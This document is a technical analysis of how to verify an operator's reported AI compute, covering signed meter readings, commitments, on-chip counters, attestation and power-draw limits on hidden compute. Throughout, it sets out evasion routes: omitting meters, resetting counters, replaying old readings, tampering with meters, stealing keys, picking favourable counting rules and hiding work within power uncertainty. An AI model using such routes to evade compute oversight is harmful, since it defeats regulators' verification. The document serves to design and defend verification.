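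Electricity suppliers can detect a missing reading because meters produce readings on a fixed schedule. For other kinds of meter, Rial and Danezis suggest that the meter sign the number of readings at the end of each period and that the customer have to hand over this signed count too. A fixed schedule is probably better for compute, because an idle chip would still have to report zero. If chips reported only while they were working, A could explain a missing reading by saying the chip had been idle.

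Meters can also link their readings so that nobody can remove one from the middle. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), a set of slides published by a software-security organisation, describes a chain in which the meter hashes each commitment together with the previous hash:

H_i = HASH(C_i | H_(i−1))

The meter signs once for the whole batch. Removing a commitment changes every later hash, so the signature no longer matches. The chain also means the meter doesn't have to send the commitments, because the customer's device can recompute them from the readings and a key it shares with the meter.

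Sequence numbers and hash chains work separately for each meter. Suppose A's three readings come not from three months but from three halls of its data centre, each with its own meter. If A leaves out two halls, the remaining meter's sequence is still complete. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the billing model to customers who, like A here, receive readings from several meters. The checker then needs a list of every meter's public key and must require a full set of readings from each.

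| What A submits | A's entry | Published total | What exposes the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readings | 311 | 761 | Nothing is missing |
| Month 3 only | 91 | 541 | A gap in the sequence numbers |
| Month 1 only | 120 | 570 | The expected number of readings |
| One hall of three | 91 | 541 | The roster of meters |

A supplier can draw up a roster fairly easily, because it knows which homes it serves and usually provides the meters. Drawing one up is harder for data centres. *Emission Impossible* says that its carbon proofs cannot validate missing data, and proposes tying carbon accounts to financial accounts to make omissions more difficult. It also suggests testing for completeness by checking that all customers' shares of a data centre's electricity add up to 100%. An operator could then lower one customer's share only by raising another's. The test works because the electricity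 meter supplies the total, but no known total includes chips that A never put on the roster.

A roster also reduces A's privacy somewhat. In Rial and Danezis's scheme, the supplier learns the number of readings as well as the bill, and if each chip had its own meter, that number would reveal the size of A's fleet. *Emission Impossible* avoids this kind of leak with a more general zero-knowledge proof. An authority signs the meter manufacturer's key, the manufacturer signs the meter's key, and the meter signs its readings. The operator proves that every reading has a valid chain of signatures without revealing the readings, the manufacturer's key or the meter's key. But if the roster were also hidden, the authority would have to confirm that it was complete.

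### From a proven sum to a share of the total

An electricity customer reveals the bill at the end, but A must keep its 311 hidden. A can submit the commitment 1524 and prove nothing more until the aggregation servers receive its shares. It could then split 78 into shares instead of 311. The servers would publish a total of 528, and A's correct signed readings would go unused. A therefore needs to prove that its shares add up to the number inside the commitment.

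Pedersen commitments offer a simple way to do this. A also splits its combined random number, 388, into shares, and the other operators do the same with theirs. The servers publish two totals, one for the figures and one for the random numbers. Anyone can multiply the four operators' commitments and check that the product opens to those two totals. If A committed to 311 but shared 78, the product commits to 761 while the servers announce 528, so the check fails. The second total reveals nothing further about any single operator. The shares must use the same modulus as the exponents, 1019 in the example.

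This check shows that something is wrong but not which operator caused it. To find out, each operator can also publish a commitment to each of its three shares. Each server checks the share it received against its commitment, and everyone checks that A's three commitments multiply to 1524. Pedersen introduced his commitments in a 1991 paper on this problem, which cryptographers call verifiable secret sharing.

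*Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani, 2017) describes a way to enforce correct inputs in more general computations. An authority, such as a genome-sequencing laboratory, certifies a person's data, and the computation accepts only certified data. The method uses garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a network of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside.

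Zhang and colleagues' method adds a modest amount of computation. It needs one ordinary signature check, plus a number of fast operations that grows with the length of the input and the desired level of security. Checking a signature inside the circuit would be much slower. They estimate that a 1024-bit RSA signature, already weak by modern standards, would take over 40 million gates. One drawback of their certificates is that the authority's work grows with the number of times a person will use the data, but this would hardly matter for a quarterly report that uses each figure once. They consider signed inputs easier to combine with secret sharing, the method a compute total would use, than with garbled circuits.

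Newer work shows how the resources needed depend on what enters the secure computation. *SecDVA* (2026), a system for valuing datasets before their sale, turns committed inputs into secret shares with tags that expose any later change. It needs two rounds of messages, and its communication grows much more slowly than the data. *SecDVA* compares this with an earlier method that recomputes hashes of the data within the secure computation. That method takes 529 seconds for 2^20 bits, which could hold 32,768 readings of the size in Microsoft's guide. Nine minutes would be tolerable once a quarter, but A's 432 million readings would take about 81 days at that rate. Adding the readings inside their commitments first and carrying only the sum into the secure computation takes much less computation.

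Some aggregation systems already include a link of this kind. In *Armadillo*, by Ma and colleagues, each participant sends a masked figure, along with commitments to the figure and to the secret key behind the mask. The participant proves that the masked figure matches these commitments, and that the key shares it gave to the parties who help remove the masks belong to the committed key. *TAPAS* (2026), which uses two servers, also has participants prove that an encrypted entry matches a commitment, and checks for inconsistencies in what they send. In both systems, participants make their own commitments. For compute, the commitment to A's figure would instead have to be the product of the commitments signed by A's meters, so the meters and the aggregation system would need compatible mathematics.

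### Meters that sign false readings

Rial and Danezis prove their protocol secure when one party cheats. They leave out the case in which a customer uses a tampered meter to cheat the supplier, because they assume nobody can tamper with the meter. If A can tamper with its meters, the protocol proves only that A's entry matches false readings.

Electricity thieves have altered meters on a large scale. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, obtained an FBI bulletin from May 2010 about a utility in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters for cash, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. They used a device that cost about $400 to connect a laptop to the optical port that technicians use, then changed the settings for recording consumption. The meters stayed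 physically intact and continued to report, so the fraud was very difficult to detect remotely.

The altered meters typically cut bills by 50% to 75%. A 75% cut would turn A's 311 into 78, the false entry in the running example. The utility checked a sample of its meters and found that about 10% had been altered. The FBI estimated that the utility's losses could reach $400 million a year.

These figures need some caution because the loss is an estimate of what the fraud might cost, and the 10% comes from one utility that already suspected widespread theft. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* points out that smart meters ended decades of rampant theft at some other utilities, but Rial and Danezis cite an analysis by McLaughlin and colleagues that found new weaknesses in smart grids that make theft easier. Smart meters may well reduce theft overall, but the Puerto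 Rican case shows that a meter can report false readings on schedule for a long time.

Signatures alone would not have stopped the fraud, but a better meter design might have stopped part of it. Two security analysts told Krebs on Security that some meters left the code for changing their settings exposed in unencrypted memory. Rial and Danezis want a small, separate measuring unit that never needs updates and runs no outside code, which would probably have been harder to reprogram.

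It might not have helped against a second method in the bulletin, which needed no software. Some customers put a strong magnet on the meter at night, when their air conditioning was running, and took it off during working hours in case a technician came. The magnet stopped the meter from measuring, but electricity still flowed. A could likewise interfere with its meters only during a large training run, and if A could predict an inspector's visits, the inspector would find nothing wrong.

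A poorly calibrated meter can produce the same low figure without fraud. Jawurek and colleagues note that German law requires electricity meters to be accurate and tamper-proof, and Rial and Danezis note that Britain has a national office to certify them. A compute agreement would need a comparable body to test its meters before A installed them.

Using more meters also makes the fraud harder, because each meter in Rial and Danezis's design has its own key, and breaking one gives no access to the others. If each of A's 100,000 chips had its own meter and an altered meter read 75% low, A would have to alter about 69,000 meters to avoid the review. With a single meter for the whole site, it would have to alter only that one. Separate keys would not help if someone at the manufacturer altered all the meters before delivery.

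It also matters who supplies the meters and who loses money when they read low. *Emission Impossible* assumes that nobody bypasses the electricity meter, and argues that the supplier has a reason to check because it bills from the same readings. In Puerto Rico, some of the utility's employees acted against its interest in accurate readings. For compute, there may be no such incentive, since the electricity supplier is paid the same whether or not A's FLOP meters are accurate.

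A regulator or rival government that supplied the meters would want them to be accurate, but A would have to worry about its privacy. Rial and Danezis explain that a dishonest supplier could fix the starting value of a meter's random-number generator before installation, then predict every r_i and open the customer's commitments. To prevent this, they suggest that the meter sign the plain readings and the customer choose the random numbers. The customer then proves in zero knowledge that the new commitments contain the signed readings, which takes more computation.

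A utility can also check for tampered meters by measuring how much electricity enters a neighbourhood. Jawurek and colleagues describe a method by Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs that privately adds up the readings of several homes, so the grid operator can compare the total with that measurement and detect electricity that no meter has recorded. Floating-point operations aren't supplied from outside, so the closest equivalent for A's chips would be a measurement of the power they draw.

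## Counters built into AI chips

The sum proof that works for electricity bills would work for operator A only if its chips produced signed readings. The most direct meter would be a counter inside each chip, next to the circuits whose operations it counts. Researchers have proposed several designs, and chips on sale already contain some of the necessary parts, but no chip on sale appears to sign a count of its own operations.

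### What a signed count needs

At 40% utilisation, each of A's chips performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 3.11 × 10^21 FLOP in a 90-day quarter. A 64-bit counter can only reach about 1.8 × 10^19, so it would restart from zero roughly every 13 hours, and its reading at the end of the quarter would reveal very little about the total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows 96 bits for the count, enough for one chip to run for about 25 million quarters before the counter restarts.

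The chip also needs a private key that A cannot read, because with a copy of the key A could sign any figure. A must also be unable to change the number between the counter and the signature. If a program on A's server reads the counter and passes the number back for signing, A can change the program to pass back a false number, and the signature on it will be valid.

Restarting chips is another way to cheat if their counters return to zero whenever they lose power. If A restarts all its chips on the last morning of the quarter, their counters show about one day's work, 3 units instead of 311, and the published total is 453. To prevent this, the chip could keep its count in memory that survives a loss of power, or sign a numbered record of every session between restarts.

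A could also submit a genuine reading from an earlier quarter when it used less compute. Cryptographers usually prevent such replays with a nonce, a number used only once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses 128-bit random nonces for licences to run a chip, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10^−25. For a counter, the checker would send the nonce and the chip would sign it together with the count, so an old signature would not match a new request.

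Finally, like an electricity meter, the chip must produce a reading for every period, even if it was idle. *Technical Options* suggests a similar rule against tampering, under which each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal and someone investigates any chip whose signal stops.

### What attestation adds

Attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. It depends on a key that the manufacturer puts into the device. When the device starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) before running it. On request, the device signs a report that includes hashes of the firmware it loaded. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with a published list of approved versions.

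NVIDIA's H100 works broadly in this way. Drawing on a RAND report, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA fuses keys into the chip at manufacture and that the chip's secure boot checks for signed firmware. A protected area of the server's main processor, called a trusted execution environment, then verifies the chip's attestation reports. This area keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

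A valid attestation would show that A's chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not how much computation the chip has done. It would support a compute figure only if the approved firmware also kept a count of that computation and signed the count with a protected key.

### Performance counters and usage allowances

Some of the counting hardware already exists. Ansari, citing RAND, lists H100 counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. A manufacturer could add a signature to these readings without designing a new chip, so this is the cheapest way to get a signed count.

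Ansari also considers it the weakest against a hostile operator, because firmware interfaces give access to the counters, which NVIDIA designed for debugging. Engineers investigating a slow program need to restart a counter or choose what it measures, and the same controls would help A produce a low reading.

Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would limit a chip's use through firmware. A regulator signs a licence that grants a specific chip a number of clock cycles. Each licence has an ID so that the chip cannot accept it twice. The chip adds the cycles to its allowance, subtracts cycles as it runs, and stops when none are left.

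Clock cycles measure time, though, and a chip running at 10% utilisation uses about as many as one running at 40%. A regulator could use the cycle count to confirm that A's chips were active for 90 days, but could conclude only that they performed at most 778 units of compute, the total at full utilisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers instead, which come closer to measuring total compute.

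In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie moves the allowance from firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block's allowance is zero when the chip starts, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops the function it controls, which makes the chip's results useless.

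A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain no secret worth stealing, because they only check signatures made elsewhere, which requires just a public key.

An allowance that counts down handles restarts better than a counter that counts up. When a chip with an allowance restarts, the operator loses any unused allowance, whereas a restart that clears an ordinary counter erases the record of work the operator would like to hide. The licences could also replace A's report, because the total the regulator has licensed is a ceiling on A's use, and unused allowances can only make that ceiling too high. But the regulator would then know roughly how much compute A used, which the private total is supposed to hide. It would also have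 to convert the allowances into FLOP, since a block that routes data does not count arithmetic.

Petrie mentions a signed log of the work each block has allowed as a possible extension. Signing would require a secret key in each block, and the design would lose the advantage of working without them. The number of blocks would still make the log hard to falsify. To avoid a review, A must hide at least 161 of its 311 units, equal to all the work of about 52,000 chips. With 1,000 blocks per chip, altering half the logs in each of those chips would take about 26 million separate changes. That protection disappears if someone changes the design before manufacture, so Petrie recommends auditing the final layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

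### The guarantee processor and its receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a FlexHEG design, which puts the security in a separate processor. Each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key that signs the processor's statements and can also disable the AI chip permanently. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it.

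The processor issues signed receipts, which are sent with the intermediate results of a computation. A receipt might list the FLOP that each of three chips contributed to a result. Another guarantee processor can add these amounts and issue a shorter receipt with only the total, or one showing that the total is below some limit.

Simple addition can count the same work twice, because chips in a cluster constantly send results back and forth. In an example from *Technical Options*, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and returns the result. If each chip keeps a single running total, the first adds the 3,000 it receives to its existing 2,000 and so counts its own work twice.

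| Event | Single running total | Log with an entry for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 performs 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | Chip 1: 2,000 |
| Chip 2 receives the result and performs 1,000 | 3,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |
| Chip 1 receives the new result | 5,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |

The remedy is to list every source separately. After each restart, a guarantee processor gives its chip a new session number and starts that session's count at zero. It sends its whole log before any data. The receiving processor copies new sources into its own log and keeps the higher of the two counts for any source already there. It adds up the entries only when someone needs a total. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log of A's 100,000 chips would take about 2.8 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips exchange.

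Receipts would help if the agreement counted only training. If A's whole data centre trained a model, the finished model's log would list every chip that had contributed, for a total of 311 units. A could no longer enter 62 by claiming that 80% of the site was serving users.

A developer could try to interrupt this record by taking a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as ordinary data. *Technical Options* would therefore require either that an auditor examine incoming data first or that the cluster wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who restarted from saved results would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

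Receipts record only work that leads to a result. If an operator abandons a training run, no later receipt includes that run's log. To produce a quarterly total of all compute, the aggregation servers would instead need each chip's own count. Adding these counts would not count any work twice, because each operation happens on one chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest using receipts for compute accounting, so that missing work would appear as a gap between the sum of an operator's receipts and the full capacity of its data centres. This method would still miss work in any data centre that the operator had not declared.

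The guarantee processor also needs a reliable figure for its own chip's compute. *Technical Options* assumes that it can get one from performance counters, from the code the chip executes or from an estimate based on power. If it relies on the existing counters, it may use a well-protected key to sign a poorly protected number. It could check the figure better by repeating a random part of the chip's work and comparing the results. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have 192 processing units, so continuously checking one would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

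### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". On-chip compute metering falls under "requires R&D". The ratings are based on published work, not on tests of hardware.

| Design | What keeps the count | Main weakness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Circuits already on the chip | Firmware can reach them, and they were made for debugging |
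| Security blocks | Thousands of small circuits, each with an allowance | No single protective boundary around them |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in an enclosure | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for international agreements. This seems sensible, but in comparing the options Ansari treats Petrie's blocks as a finished metering design, while Petrie proposes them mainly as an off-switch.

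None of the designs would be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. *Technical Options* estimates that this process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on a built-in version, because older chips remain useful for years. Adding a guarantee processor to existing chips could be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one such version in under two years. The prototype that *Technical Options* mentions measures power instead of counting operations.

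### What counts as an operation

Even with a perfect counter, it would be unclear whether A should report hardware FLOP or model FLOP. Hardware FLOP are the operations a chip executes, while model FLOP are the operations the model's mathematics requires, assuming the chips do nothing twice. The two differ mainly because training needs a lot of memory, and chips can save memory by repeating operations instead of storing their results.

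A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes some text. A backward pass then uses the intermediate results of the forward pass to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. Storing all these results can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they execute eight, a third more than the estimate. In the example from *Mechanisms*, the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared 10^25. The excess is half, so the chips must also have duplicated other work, perhaps by repeating steps after a crash.

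A chip's counter includes repeated multiplications as well as new ones, so the chip can only sign a figure for hardware FLOP. To report model FLOP, an operator has to subtract the repeated operations, and the amount subtracted depends on the operator's own description of its software. An agreement that counts hardware FLOP avoids this problem, although developers who recompute values to save memory could fairly complain that they appear to use more compute than others who train the same model.

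An agreement might give 8-bit operations half the weight of 16-bit ones, since chips typically run them twice as fast. But some 8-bit formats represent whole numbers, and a counter that recorded only floating-point operations would miss all operations on them.

Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four numbers. A counter could record each group as four multiplications, based on its size, or as two, based on the work the chip did. A counter that records instructions needs a table of the FLOP for each kind of instruction, since one instruction can start many multiplications and additions. If an entry in the table is too low, every reading that relies on it will be too low.

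Suppose A's chips executed all 311 units in an 8-bit floating-point format and repeated the whole forward pass throughout training. Suppose also that their counters are accurate and that A reports honestly under whatever rule applies.

| Counting rule | A's entry | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation the chips executed | 311 | 761 |
| Model FLOP only | 233 | 683 |
| 8-bit operations at half weight | 156 | 606 |
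| Model FLOP only, with 8-bit operations at half weight | 117 | 567 |

Either adjustment alone leaves the total above the threshold of 600, but together they bring it low enough to avoid the review. A can defend both on technical grounds. If the agreement doesn't specify the rule, A may choose whichever combination suits it without tampering with a meter. It would be safer to have the chips sign separate counts for each format and type of operation, so that the same public weights could apply to every operator.

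*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that at least one AI laboratory estimate the computing power used for a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. The aim was to make claims about compute easier to compare, which would also require an agreed counting rule.

### What NVIDIA's chips and software report

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, is probably the closest product to a fleet-wide compute meter. A program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view health checks, alerts and an inventory of its chips. According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, the service is free and covers the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

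The measurements NVIDIA lists include power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the condition of connections between chips, but not a FLOP total. Utilisation may not give A the figure it needs, because monitoring software often uses the word for the share of time a chip was doing anything at all. A chip that was busy all day might show 100% utilisation but have reached only 40% of its peak rate.

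The service also uses attestation to check each chip's integrity. The program on the server gathers evidence of that integrity and signs it with certificates stored on the device, and NVIDIA's remote attestation service compares the evidence with reference values for approved firmware. NVIDIA describes the signature as covering this evidence, but does not claim that the chips sign their utilisation readings, which pass through software on the operator's own server. An operator could therefore send false readings for genuine chips.

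Participation is also voluntary, since NVIDIA announced the software as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, with open-source code for the part that runs on their servers. A could install it on 25,000 chips and leave out the other 75,000. NVIDIA has emphasised that the service contains no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor, as Converge Digest reported, and that it cannot change how the chips behave. That reassures customers, but it also means the service cannot make them report.

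*Technical Options* describes efforts by two other companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to create signed records of the software and data that a machine loads for AI workloads. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the initial software and a temporary key, which then signs whatever the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs could estimate the FLOP of a training run, but would also learn a good deal about how the developer trains its models. The developer could still keep work out of the records by running it on machines without the recording software.

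In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described ten chip-export checks that governments or companies could put into practice within about a year. One uses the chips' existing attestation to estimate their location from how long they take to respond to trusted servers, but none uses a signed count of operations.

NVIDIA controls the keys fused into its chips, signs their firmware and runs the service that checks attestations. If it did add such a count, it could approve firmware that counted incorrectly. A government that distrusted NVIDIA or the United States might reject readings from an otherwise sound counter. *Technical Options* proposes that firmware updates require signatures from several parties, and that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys so that anyone could compare the lists.

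### Keys in a building the operator owns

Chip companies developed attestation largely for cloud customers, who want to know that other people's software on a rented machine cannot read their data. In a compute agreement, the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who controls the building and has staff and as much time as needed. *Mechanisms* identifies protecting a chip's private key as the main security problem for remote checks of its location, since anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's response. They could also use the key to sign a false count.

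In 2025, researchers recovered attestation keys from server processors they had physical access to. A compromised key could also weaken trust in the AI chips attached to the server, because a protected area of the main processor verifies the H100's attestation reports.

*Technical Options* notes that, as of April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing, the set of protections that includes attestation, could resist sophisticated physical tampering. That limit is reasonable for a product whose buyers trust the cloud company to guard its buildings, but under a compute agreement the most important potential attacker is the company that holds the chips. Attacks that need no special equipment also have a long history. Ansari lists several that defeated Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, and concludes that such protection is difficult to make reliable in practice.

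How much A gains from a stolen key depends on how the checker uses the roster. If the checker accepts only one reading from each chip on the roster, A would need the keys of about 52,000 chips to bring the total down to 600, even if it reported zero for each of those chips. But if the checker accepts any genuine key without verifying which chip it belongs to, A could use one key to sign readings for its entire fleet.

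An enclosure that erases the key when someone opens it would make each theft harder. Secure modules that banks and others use for cryptography already work this way. AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to remove it. A large enclosure around many chips would be easier to build than one around each chip, but staff would have to open it more often for repairs. *Technical Options* says national governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

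*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that features built into chips will eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but warns that existing chips may be too insecure to use and may need replacing. Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. This standard seems more realistic for A, which would have to open tens of thousands of enclosures without leaving visible damage. *Technical Options* suggests comparing a chip's reported activity with its power use, which an operator would struggle to falsify without altering the hardware.

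## Measuring power outside the chip: the A100 experiments

Every operation a chip performs uses electricity, which an inspector can measure without relying on the chip. The inspector could attach their own meter to the power cable, so the readings would not pass through operator A's software. If A reported 10% utilisation while its chips drew the power of a much busier fleet, the report would be inconsistent with the meter readings.

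The chips' own sensors cannot provide that independence because the operator's software reads them, as Gargiulo and Kulp note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how an inspector could use power readings to check declared compute. The inspector would multiply the power the chips drew by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, add up the results over the period and compare the sum with the declared work. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the inspector would have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and other equipment. Metering each chip separately would remove most of that uncertainty, though it might require new server designs with a small device between every chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also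 have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

A meter on the site's supply has a clear advantage over signed counters because it measures the power drawn by every chip connected behind it, including any that A left off its roster.

Converting energy into operations is the hard part. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation a deceptive operator could hide from an inspector who has a correct power reading. They found that the reading alone sets only a loose limit.

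### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r·F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing. F includes every operation the chip executes, so the model uses hardware FLOP. F also includes integer operations.

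If r and P₀ were known constants, the inspector could subtract P₀ from the reading, divide by r and obtain F. But r depends on what the chip is doing:

r = α·(C/N)·V²

A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny circuits. C is their total capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), α is the share of it that switches in a clock cycle, N is the number of operations per cycle, and V is the voltage. The clock speed cancels out because a faster clock raises the power and the rate of operations in the same proportion. Clock speed still matters indirectly because chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster. The operator can influence α, C/N and V, and a power meter doesn't measure any of them.

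Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect on an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100. They had the chip multiply matrices of a fixed size in five number formats, with six patterns of data, and with the data either held on the chip or fetched from its main memory. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data pattern by a factor of 1.88, and the storage location by a factor of 1.04. They did not vary the voltage, but estimated from other work that doing so could change the energy by a further factor of about 1.5.

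Energy use per operation was lowest, at 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), with 8-bit whole numbers that were all zero. It was highest, at 19.5 pJ, with 32-bit numbers chosen so that every bit flipped from one value to the next. The same amount of energy could therefore power 25 times as many operations in the first case as in the second.

Other studies have also found that a chip's power draw depends on the data, even though the chip performs the same number of multiplications whatever the values are. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on software for training language models, reviews two experiments on A100s. In one, matrices of random numbers drew 67% more power than matrices of fixed values, although the chip ran about 4% slower. In the other, changes in the data altered the power by nearly 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input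 Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random numbers increase power draw because they make more bits flip between one cycle and the next.

### How much work could fit inside the uncertainty

The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran in the declared number format. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so an inspector would need another method, such as re-running a sample of the work.

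Hidden work can only add to the energy used, so the inspector checks only for readings that are too high. A reading passes if the declared work could account for it at the highest plausible energy per operation and overhead. If the declared work used less energy than that, hidden work could have used the difference and the reading would still pass.

Suppose A's chips were A100s and A declared 10% utilisation. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the declared work would be 31.2 trillion per second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a 16-bit operation could use from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, so the power needed for the declared work is uncertain by 34 watts. The overhead is uncertain by another 41.2 watts. Together, these 75 watts could power about 147 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, or 47% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. A's false entry of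 78 hides 30% of capacity, so on these figures the meter reading would not be enough to rule it out.

The general bound follows the same steps. Let C_dec be the number of declared operations, C_hid the number of hidden ones and E₀ the overhead energy over the period. The total energy is

E = r_dec·C_dec + r_hid·C_hid + E₀

The inspector raises no alarm as long as

E ≤ r_high·C_dec + E₀,high

The most hidden work fits when the declared work costs its minimum, r_low, and the overhead is also at its minimum. If ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy, then

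C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low)·C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_hid

Dividing both sides by the number of operations the chip could perform over the whole period in the declared format turns this into a share of capacity. Writing h for the declared utilisation, the energy limit becomes s·h + b, where

s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hid

b = ΔP₀ / (r_hid·F_max)

ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, and F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

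Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, it can amount to at most (1 − h)·γ. Both limits apply, so Kimpson and colleagues take the smaller:

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

More declared work means more uncertainty about energy but less time for anything else. The first expression rises with h and the second falls, so β is largest where they are equal:

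h = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

This holds if b is less than γ. An operator can choose its declared utilisation, so an inspector who wants a guarantee has to assume this worst case.

### The result for the A100

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, 16-bit | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation | Lowest and highest costs among the 16-bit tests |
| Hidden work, 8-bit | 0.51 pJ per operation | Rise in energy when the chip did extra 8-bit work |
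| Uncertain overhead | 41.2 watts | Range of idle readings, plus an allowance for meter error |
| Relative speed, γ | 2 | Published peaks of 624 and 312 trillion operations per second |

The overhead varies because an idle chip can be in several states. A cold A100 that had not yet opened a program drew 62.9 watts, while one that had just finished a heavy job briefly drew 96.2. Kimpson and colleagues extended this range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

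At 0.51 pJ each, 312 trillion operations per second use about 159 watts. The two constants are therefore

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / 159 ≈ 0.26

and the worst case is

β ≈ 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

at a declared utilisation of (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2), or about 42%.

A value above 1 means that the meter cannot rule out a number of hidden operations greater than the chip could have performed in the entire period in its declared format. This is physically possible because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 42% declared utilisation, the remaining 58% of the time is enough for 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as the chip could perform in the whole period in 16-bit format. If the inspector knew that any hidden work also used a 16-bit format, the worst case would fall to 0.66.

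The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that real runs may not be able to reach, because the formula assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all be at their most favourable values at once. To find out how much was possible in practice, Kimpson and colleagues constructed test runs on another A100. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity, at a declared utilisation of 21.6%, where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for a meter combined with a check of the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

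In another of these runs, with 15% declared utilisation, undeclared work equal to 29% of capacity passed. If the same held for A's fleet, A could report 15% instead of 40% and enter 117 units. The total would be 567, under the threshold of 600.

The test runs prove that the energy total is ambiguous, but not that someone could conceal useful training on that scale. The hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, close to the 0.51 pJ that Kimpson and colleagues measured for multiplying zeros. Multiplying zeros achieves nothing, so hidden training would probably use more energy per operation.

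### What would narrow the range

With further checks and assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the worst case from 1.16 to 0.059. The table adds them one at a time. Its last two columns give the lowest entry that would be consistent with the meter, and the total that entry would produce. Both columns apply the formula to A's true figure of 311 units, as if each of A's chips behaved like the A100 relative to its own capacity.

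| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case β | A's lowest entry | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 35 | 485 |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 | 100 | 550 |
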